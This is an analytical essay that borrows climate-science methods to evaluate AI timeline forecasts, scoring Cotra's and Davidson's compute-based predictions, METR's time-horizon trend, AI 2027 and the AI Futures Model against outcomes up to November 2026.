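Natural variability is the largest source of uncertainty at first, and the choice of scenario is the largest by the end of the century. In mid-century, the largest source depends on which collection of models is used. Scenarios in CMIP5 begin to diverge about a decade earlier than those in CMIP6. The newer models also differ more in how strongly the climate responds, so better models did not narrow the range of projections. Lehner and colleagues narrowed it somewhat by giving more weight to models that reproduced the warming from 1981 to 2014.

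The shares also vary by place. In Hawkins and Sutton's analysis, model differences still dominated at high latitudes near the end of the century, while differences between scenarios dominated in the tropics. Uncertainty in the global average was lowest, relative to the expected warming, about 40 years ahead. Earlier, natural fluctuations are large compared with the warming, and later the differences between scenarios dominate. For the British Isles, the minimum came about 65 years ahead, because fluctuations are larger in a small region.

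AI forecasters could borrow climate science's method of running separately built models on the same inputs. A sensitivity analysis divides the variance among one chain's inputs, whereas this method also measures error in the relations between variables. A forecaster could give GATE, the AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model the same path for compute and compare the results. The three would first need a common output, because GATE predicts the share of tasks that AI can automate and the other two predict dates for different milestones. Agreement between them would be weaker evidence if they shared assumptions, as the AI Futures Model does with Davidson's model and as climate models do with each other.

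The timing in the table does not apply to AI. Emissions scenarios make little difference to temperature for about 30 years, partly because gases already emitted cause much of the early warming. Spending on chips affects AI much sooner. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a slowdown delays even a milestone due only a year after the slowdown starts. Noise also fades faster in AI. Natural variability can hide or reverse a warming trend for a decade, but a measurement error shared by every time horizon shifts a forecast date by only a few months at the current pace.

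### A direct relation that replaces several links

Warming from carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total people have emitted since industrialisation. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated about 0.45°C of warming for every trillion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. A forecaster who knows total emissions can therefore estimate the warming in one step, without working out the concentration in each year.

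Warming rises almost linearly with cumulative emissions because nonlinear effects in several links offset one another. Heating rises with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so going from 420 to 560 parts per million adds about 29 per cent less heating than going from the pre-industrial 280 to 420. As emissions accumulate, however, the oceans and land absorb a smaller share of each new tonne, so each tonne raises the concentration more. The ocean also takes up heat less effectively, which leaves more of it to warm the surface.

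A chain that included the logarithm but assumed a fixed rate of absorption would predict too little warming from later emissions. Correcting one link can therefore make a forecast worse than the straight line. The line's slope is still uncertain, with its highest likely value 2.3 times the lowest, but the slope combines the uncertainty of several links into a single number that researchers can check against observations.

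Lehner and colleagues found that projections of global rainfall differed more in CMIP6 than in CMIP5 when plotted against time. When they plotted rainfall against global temperature, the spread was almost identical in both collections, so the extra disagreement came from how much warming the models projected. New and Hulme had used a similar shortcut for regional climate by expressing each model's regional change per degree of global warming. For temperature in the British Isles, however, the CMIP6 models still disagreed slightly more than the CMIP5 models after this adjustment.

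The climate example only partly supports extrapolating AI capabilities over time. Climate scientists plot warming against total emissions, so their line still holds if people emit faster or slower. A trend in warming over time would fail if emissions changed, and the time-horizon trend has the same weakness when compute growth changes. The closest AI equivalent to the climate line is the AI Futures Model's line relating the ECI to the logarithm of effective compute. Its developers matched that line to one score and one rate of change, whereas climate scientists have a physical explanation for theirs and have tested it in many models. When reasoning models changed the slope of capability trends in 2024, there was no comparable theory for predicting where the old trend would stop.

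### Forecasts that depend on a choice

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, describes climate projections as predictions that depend on a particular scenario. In 1988, James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published three such projections. Scenario A had high emissions, Scenario C had drastic cuts, and Scenario B, which they judged perhaps the most plausible, lay in between. Using scenarios let them project how the climate would respond without predicting what governments would do.

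Dessai and Hulme projected 1.2°C of warming by 2100 if the world adopts clean technology and climate sensitivity is low, and 4.3°C if population growth is high, technology changes slowly and climate sensitivity is high. Using separate scenarios also let them test the effect of emissions cuts like those in the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, in each one. The cuts greatly reduced warming in the high-emissions scenario but made little difference in the clean-technology one.

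Climate scientists disagree about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. New and Hulme at first gave their four scenarios equal probabilities, because planners need a probability for the final outcome. Lehner and colleagues point out that the scenarios have no assigned probabilities, so an average across them is no more likely to occur than any single one. Planners can sometimes do without these probabilities. For example, Smith and colleagues describe advice from British regulators that developers of new nuclear plants consider a credible worst case for flooding. Mearns, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Research*, recommend starting from the decision, because researchers cannot remove many of the uncertainties before someone has to act.

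Much of this applies to AI. Investment, export controls and government limits on compute are human choices, and a forecaster can give a separate date for each path, as Whitfill and colleagues did. The separation is less clean than in climate science, though, because AI capabilities can affect later spending, as in GATE. Climate modellers can usually treat emissions as an outside input, but an AI forecaster who fixes the spending path in advance removes this feedback. Anyone who wants a single date also has to decide how likely each path is, and should report that judgement with the date.

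### Scoring old forecasts with corrected inputs

Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections of global temperature published from 1970 to 2001. The projected warming was consistent with observations in 10 of them. To allow for wrong inputs, they also compared the warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. On this measure, 14 of the projections were consistent with observations.

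They did not rerun the old models with the true emissions. For both the projections and the observations, they calculated:

implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. Dividing warming by forcing separates errors in the inputs from errors in the modelled response, as Hansen's Scenario B shows. It projected 54 per cent too much warming, but its forcing also grew 27 per cent faster than the best estimate of the real forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves roughly 21 per cent too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. More than half of the miss therefore came from the inputs, mostly because the scenario overestimated methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases.

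The correction can also show that a forecast was right by accident. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing. Gavin Schmidt, who co-wrote the study, explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that Mitchell's model was too sensitive and its forcing too low, so the errors cancelled.

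The count of 14 calls for some caution. A projection passed if the 95 per cent interval for its error included zero, which is easier when the record is short and noisy. The average score was 0.69 on both measures, so the correction helped some projections and hurt others. The correction also works badly when the assumed inputs differ greatly from the real ones, as in Scenario C, where forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000.

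Forecasters can apply the method to compute-based AI predictions made before 2023, but they have fewer years of observations. Hausfather and colleagues had up to 40 years for each projection and left a 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years was too short. AI's fast growth partly makes up for this, since a few years can be enough to tell a good forecast from a bad one. To handle uncertain inputs, the climate team compared each projection with 5,000 combinations of temperature records and forcing estimates. An AI forecaster could do the same with a range of estimates for training compute.

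Algorithmic progress is harder to handle because researchers usually infer it from capability. If a forecaster puts the inferred value back into a chain as the true one, the chain will reproduce the observed capability even if its formula is wrong. A fair test needs an independent estimate, such as one from training old and new designs side by side.

Scoring past forecasts also requires a unit that stays the same. A degree of warming meant the same thing in 1970 and 2017, but AI benchmarks saturate within a few years and no instrument measures whether AI is "transformative". Old predictions of chip prices, spending and training compute are therefore easier to score than predictions of what AI would be able to do.

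## How compute-based predictions made before 2023 turned out

Forecasters can check old AI forecasts against what happened, as Hausfather and colleagues did with old climate projections, but only for the early links in the chain from chips to capabilities. They know roughly what chips cost, what companies spent and how large their training runs were up to 2026. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so forecasters can't yet check the predicted dates.

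### Forecasts from the speed of the brain

Moravec's 1988 forecast was wrong about how computing speed relates to AI capability. Supercomputers passed his estimate of the brain's speed before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. In 1999 he moved his predicted date for human-level AI from 2010 to 2040.

Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same method around 2000, and both got dates in the late 2020s. Those dates are still plausible at the end of 2026. It is harder to credit the method, because it had also produced 2010 and 2040, and guesses spread over 30 years have a good chance of including one near the truth.

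### Benchmark scores from loss

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) made predictions that new models could test within a few years. Finnveden rescaled the published benchmark scores of GPT-3 and its smaller versions so that zero meant guessing and one meant his estimate of the best possible score. He used a scaling law to predict the loss of a larger model from its number of parameters and amount of text, then extended each benchmark's trend to that loss. He did this with both S-curves, which assumed that progress would soon slow, and straight lines, which assumed steady gains until a model reached perhaps 80 to 90 per cent of the maximum. He thought either could turn out to be right.

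In spring 2022 Google published PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about eight times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden added its scores to the graph in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*. That same spring, DeepMind's Chinchilla results showed that the older OpenAI scaling law divided compute inefficiently between parameters and training text. One reader of the updated graph judged by eye that a performance needing 10²⁷ FLOP under the old law would now need about 10²⁵. The reader was unsure of this estimate, but if it is right and training compute grows fivefold a year, a forecast using the old law would have predicted that performance almost three years too late, even with perfect curves from loss to scores.

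Those curves seem to have had roughly the right shape. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined 11 model architectures at 36 sizes. Across five orders of magnitude of compute, overall scores on two large collections of tasks rose fairly smoothly along an S-curve. The models all came before the reasoning models of 2024, which scored higher without a lower loss. A forecaster using Finnveden's method would have missed that gain too, and both errors make the predicted dates too late.

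### Cotra's forecast for 2025

In her 2020 forecast, Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. She also assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this figure would double every 2.5 years, which gives 4 × 10¹⁷ for 2025. The run would therefore use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest run of 2025 that Epoch AI knew of, used about 5 × 10²⁶.

That forecast was remarkably good, though partly by luck, because two errors almost cancelled. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, so a dollar bought about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Cotra's spending figure was double the actual amount, and her figure for FLOP per dollar was 2.5 times too low. Extending her trends by a year gives 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2026, well inside the range of 3 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra.

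Correcting only one of the two errors would have made the forecast less accurate. In 2022 Cotra decided that her starting figure for FLOP per dollar had been nearly ten times too low, because she had used an older chip, ignored the discounts that large companies get and assumed too low a utilisation. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, her revised figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At that figure, a $1 billion training run would use almost eight times as much compute as Grok 4's. In the same update, however, Cotra became less confident of a billion-dollar run.

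Cotra's forecasts of physical compute also compare well with other people's. The XPT tournament, held in 2022, included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but a run had passed that by 2023. They expected spending to double every 8.4 years and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. Putting their medians into Cotra's model moves its median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090, mostly because they expected spending to grow slowly.

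### The error in algorithmic progress

The superforecasters predicted algorithmic progress better than Cotra did. They expected the compute needed for a fixed image-recognition result to halve every 1.6 years, an efficiency gain of about 54 per cent a year, while Cotra's assumption amounted to about 30 per cent. The usual figure for language models since then is 200 per cent a year, or a threefold gain.

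Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten traces the error to the task used to measure algorithmic progress. Later research found that the measured rate can differ by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones. The task used, matching a 2012 image classifier, was an easy one. Cotra expected a narrow benchmark to make progress look too fast, so she adjusted the measured rate downwards when it was already too low.

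Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 report card for the total growth in effective compute. The report card compares Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. The measured total combines the threefold gain from algorithms with a 3.6-fold gain in physical compute, which happens to match the growth Cotra and Davidson expected for effective compute.

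Crox puts the growth in Davidson's original model at only about 2.5-fold a year, close to the 2.4-fold that Cotra's trends give after 2025. The spending she projected grows faster before 2025, from at least $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion, so the higher figure may describe the early years. The table shows how long growth of 12 orders of magnitude takes at each rate, which is roughly the gap between GPT-3 and Cotra's central requirement.

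| Growth in effective compute per year | Basis | Years needed | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Crox's figure for the original model | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | Alexander's figure for both forecasts | 22 | 2042 |
| 8.3-fold | Alexander's figure, with only algorithms corrected | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold | Measured | 12 | 2032 |

The slowest rate, 2.5-fold, gives almost exactly Cotra's published median, which suggests that it describes her long-run assumptions better than 3.6-fold does. After five years, growth at the measured rate is about 230 times higher than at the 3.6-fold rate and about 1,400 times higher than at the 2.5-fold rate. Alexander argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. That holds if the old rate was 3.6-fold, but if it was 2.5-fold, the same correction gives 5.8-fold growth and a date of about 2036.

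Alexander also notes that the smaller errors were in the same direction as the large one. AI companies' spending on compute has grown much faster than a doubling every two years, and chips have improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023, compared with Cotra's 32 per cent. She and Davidson left out the growing length of training runs. If these three errors and the one in algorithmic progress had been independent, and equally likely to go either way, all four would have been in the same direction only one time in eight. A common cause seems more likely. Excitement about AI probably led to larger budgets, longer training runs and more researchers at the same time.

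### Hobbhahn's criticism

In 2022, Hobbhahn criticized Cotra's model for using fixed values for algorithmic progress and the falling price of computation. He thought the model was overconfident because it didn't treat both as distributions that change over time.

Hobbhahn also reworked the model with his own estimates. He assumed that algorithms halve the compute requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and he gave less weight to the genome and evolution anchors. His median was 2036, compared with 2052 in Cotra's original. He was right to assume faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but his rate, a gain of 54 to 70 per cent a year, was still less than half the actual one. He had two more years of data than Cotra, and he has since moved his median to 2030 or earlier.

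Using a distribution for algorithmic progress would probably not have corrected Cotra's original forecast. The studies she consulted suggested that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every 13 to 36 months. The true rate was a threefold yearly gain, which means halving every 7.6 months. If she had treated the studies' figures as an 80 per cent range on a logarithmic scale, her simulation would have drawn a rate at least that fast about once in 250 runs.

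A distribution would still have shown how much depended on this input. If physical compute grows 1.9-fold a year, crossing 12 orders of magnitude takes 31 years at the slow end of the range and 21 years at the fast end. That ten-year difference, based on evidence Cotra already had, would have been a good reason for her to spend more time on this input.

### Was the structure sound?

According to Alexander, putting Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model moves its predicted date from 2043 to about 2030. He concludes that the approach was good and that the error came from wrong values for compute growth and algorithmic progress.

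Crox's calculation supports only part of this. The version of the model he used gave 2040 before any changes. Correcting the growth of compute and algorithms moved the date to late 2034. Also lowering the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP moved it to late 2028. Crox's average was 2030 after he allowed for slower growth in spending and considered faster and slower scenarios.

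The lower compute requirement is a judgement. Crox guessed that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks (range 1 to 10 per cent), and admitted that this was hard to ground in data. He then used Davidson's estimate of the distance from partial to full automation to calculate how much more compute developers would need. Nearly four orders of magnitude of the correction therefore came from the link in the forecast that nobody can check yet.

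Cotra's own revision relied on the same link. When she moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 in 2022, her first reason was that AI could be transformative by automating most AI research, without automating all of science. She thought this would take a smaller model and shorter training tasks. She did not mainly correct her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, which turned out to contain the largest measurable error.

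Replacing Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with threefold a year conflicts with another part of her model. She capped the gains from algorithms by 2100 at a hundredfold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor. At threefold a year, algorithms pass the first cap in just over four years and the second in a little over six. Either the caps were far too low, or much of the measured progress would not help to train a transformative model, as Cotra suspected in 2020. Keeping the cap delays the medium-horizon date from about 2031 to about 2035, even if physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year.

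Alexander also supports the structure by noting that 2030 matches what forecasters now expect. This compares forecasts with each other, and some of the newer ones, such as the AI Futures Model, aren't fully independent because they reuse much of Davidson's chain. The threefold rate isn't fully independent either, since researchers often infer algorithmic progress from gains in capability.

In its summary of Davidson's framework, Open Philanthropy states the assumption that better software only reduces the compute needed and that AI advances by scaling up the current approach. This is the assumption that has had a real test, and six years of progress have mostly fitted it. A critic of Alexander's retrospective replies that reasoning models changed how capability scales, because developers can now also use more compute each time a model answers. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 with much less extra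 training compute than earlier generations had needed. Forecasters can count that gain as algorithmic progress, but only after seeing it, so the framework has held up partly because almost any improvement can be made to fit it.

Faster growth makes the forecast less sensitive to the anchors. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objected that Cotra's compute requirement spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, so the report should hardly reduce anyone's uncertainty about the date. Crossing 20 orders of magnitude takes 50 years at 2.5-fold annual growth and 19 years at 10.7-fold. The table gives the date when effective compute reaches each anchor's median, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and ignoring all ceilings.

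| Anchor | Weight | Date at 2.5-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short-horizon network | 20% | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10% | 2045 | 2030 |
| Medium-horizon network | 30% | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long-horizon network | 15% | 2055 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10% | 2065 | 2037 |

At the measured growth rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median in about 2025, and no transformative AI appeared. Cotra gave that anchor only 5 per cent of the weight, so this counts very little against her model. The next few years will be a much harder test of it. If growth continues at this pace, effective compute will pass the medians of anchors with 65 per cent of the weight by about 2031. If transformative AI is still absent a few years after that, the remaining error would be in the estimated compute requirement, so better values for spending,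 chips and algorithms could not correct the forecast.

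## Which approach has forecast better since 2023?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of transformative AI, but several newer, shorter-range forecasts can already be checked against outcomes. Direct extrapolation has a good record on benchmark scores a year ahead. Beyond that, neither approach has a clear lead, and the two are hard to compare because the most detailed recent chain, the AI Futures Model, takes its end point from measured trends.

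### The seven-month trend against 2026

In March 2025 the best model's time horizon was about an hour, and METR's long-run trend had it doubling every seven months. Over the next 20 months that makes 2.9 doublings, or about 7 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours, which the trend would not have reached for another 13 months, until December 2027.

Other extrapolations from the same month would have done better. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* started from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Applied to the one-hour horizon, that rate gives 22 hours if it stays constant and 48 hours if each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The measured figure lies between them, but a forecaster could not have known from the March 2025 data to prefer these curves to the seven-month doubling trend.

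METR also changed its tasks. According to Newsroom America, the November suite added tasks that were far longer than the original ones, and others that were more open-ended. The previous change, in January, moved some models' horizons up or down by about half, too little to explain a nearly fourfold miss, but the effect this time may have been larger. If horizons grow tenfold a year and the best model now has a horizon of 27 hours, the best model of November 2025 should have had one of 2.7 hours on the new tasks. METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours on the old ones. If both models are close to the trend, the new suite gives shorter horizons than the old one, and the 2025 forecast missed by more than it appears to have.

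*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, used a causal argument to adjust the trend. It put growth at tenfold a year and expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. The reasoning was sensible, but growth was still tenfold a year by November. The forecast could still prove right if growth slows by the end of 2027.

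A straight line has also fit the ECI well. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and adding 14 points a year gives 166 for October 2026. That month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had both scored 166 and that two other models had scored higher. Epoch AI fitted the 14-point rate partly to models released after GPT-5, so the match shows that growth stayed roughly linear, not that anyone predicted it.

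### What forecasters expected of 2025

In a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, 421 people forecast around the end of 2024 where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
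| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were good, considering that most of the scores rose by more than half. The largest miss was on Cybench, where many of the forecasters who explained their answers argued from how hard the test seemed, or expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on hacking, instead of extending the existing trend.

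Extending a trend did not help forecast revenue. Many respondents assumed growth of two- to threefold a year, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Although the survey's starting figure was also out of date, even threefold growth from the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion.

The respondents who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted the next year's benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. Accuracy on these benchmarks is therefore little help in judging who is right about the more distant date, because people can agree on every score in the table and still disagree about what the scores mean for real work.

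### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* made more specific predictions than the survey did, and its creators, the AI Futures Project, have graded them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

That figure depends on how much weight compute gets. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which grew mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The mean across all 15 predictions is 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The group preferred to average by category, which lowered the result, because it thinks most of its uncertainty is about what capability a given amount of compute will produce. So forecasts for the early links were again more accurate than those for the late ones.

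The later predictions missed in different directions:

- *AI 2027* expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The 80 per cent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the group had published, which contained an error.
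- AI's uplift to software research was behind, mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of where uplift stood at the start.

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and described AI taking over its own development during 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 to 51 months, which gives a date between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then used its chained model to allow for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. In August 2026 the group repeated the grading and put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent.

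A scenario that predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred is still a respectable forecast, and more useful than one that predicted no progress. But the scenario's accuracy can't be credited to chained modelling, because one of the two methods behind its coding date extended the time-horizon trend.

### Dates that moved both ways

In December 2025 the AI Futures Model forecast full coding automation several years later than its predecessor had. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

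Most of the reasons for the update came from METR's measurements, although the chain supplied the forecast's structure. The group adopted METR's January suite, added newly tested models and shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that cut alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

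By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Lifland's 80 per cent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The group was somewhat more confident than before, partly because its three ways of setting the compute requirement gave similar dates.

Those three calibrations shared a projection of effective compute and their inputs influenced one another, so they were not independent evidence. Kokotajlo got his target uplift of 20 by lowering the 32 that the full model gave. His doubling time for uplift minus one began with surveys of Anthropic's staff, which implied about two months. Correcting for a model that was above Anthropic's ECI trend raised it to 3.5 months. He settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who both thought growth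 was slower. With 3.5 months, his simple uplift calculation gives November 2027 instead of May 2028.

### The surprise of November 2026

A test of the AI Futures Model came within three months. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main finding was that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

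METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

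If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared this speed-up with their August forecasts. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4 per cent. On this one measure, actual progress was by then five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

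METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The August forecast may therefore have missed partly because it started from an outdated picture of what AI was doing inside the company.

The group responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, was February 2027. Requiring the futures to also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later. Simpler extrapolations of research skill, reported uplift and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters on the team now expect this milestone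 in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

Filtering is a reasonable way to update a simulation, but it assumes that the simulation's structure was right and only its parameter values were off. If the formula for AI's effect on research was wrong, filtering will select extreme parameter values that compensate for the error, and the forecast will keep using them. Lifland and colleagues considered both kinds of explanation and reached no firm conclusion.

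Cotra worked backwards through the same links to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. If compute growth and better algorithms each normally supply half of progress, doubling the overall rate of progress while compute growth stays the same requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour must speed up by the square of that, or ninefold. She thinks the figure today may be about ten, because good ideas have since become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

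This backward chain enlarges errors. METR's range for the pace is 1.3 to 3, which the same arithmetic converts to a labour uplift of 2.6 to 25. A 2.3-fold range in the measurement becomes an almost tenfold range in uplift, so the agreement with the staff's own figure is less impressive than it looks.

### Is the speed-up general?

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

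The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose reasoning models took the lead. Anthropic didn't speed up then, but its scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. This would explain why the best ECI score stayed close to a straight line while Anthropic's pace doubled. It doesn't explain why METR, which saw the redacted data, attributed most of the current pace to AI.

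Research compute is another possible explanation for the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Allowing for that brings the share of the acceleration due to AI below half, which would put the AI-driven pace under about 1.45 instead of 1.7. The August forecast would then have missed by much less.

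Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no change of slope. Anthropic's internal models make that reading harder to defend. Mowshowitz adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so people outside the AI Futures Project were surprised too.

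By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published a month earlier, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, with some parts of the work becoming automated and people still involved. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and investment. The two companies may simply differ. Google's position is also less settled than the report suggests, because The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

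The November evidence counts against the chain's estimate of how strongly AI speeds up research, though how much depends on which explanation is right. Direct extrapolation did no better on this question. A straight line through Anthropic's scores up to October 2025 gives no probability to a doubling of the pace, whereas the chain at least included a mechanism for one.

### When compute slows

The two approaches have to disagree if compute growth slows, because a trend line contains no compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker set out the compute-based forecast for this case, and their derivation is short. The time horizon is some function F of effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the gain from algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E, and ideas get harder to find as A rises. When E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growth proportional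 to it:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Here λ measures how much experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, then:

growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

ε is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, so ε must have been constant, which makes F a power law. This is why, in their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

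To test whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family differ in compute but share the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The trend flattened at the highest compute, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text. Adjusting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the explained variation to 95 per cent. They do not call the result decisive, since it rests on two families.

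The estimated ε is 0.454, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. The paper takes λ/β to be about 0.95 at OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, the formula gives a horizon doubling time of 6.8 months, which matches the trend up to 2025.

The compute-based rule does not match 2026. Under this rule, tenfold yearly growth in the horizon would need research compute to grow about 13-fold a year, but OpenAI's grew about fourfold in 2025. The rule would therefore have missed the recent speed-up by about as much as the seven-month line did. Something other than compute was pushing horizons up, probably post-training, AI's help with research (which the main version of the model leaves out), or both.

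The predicted delays under OpenAI's spending plans, such as reaching a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, depend on two further choices. Letting ε fall as compute grows, as the flattening at the top suggests it might, raises the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the formula matters much less, because halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the horizon by 45 per cent instead of 50.

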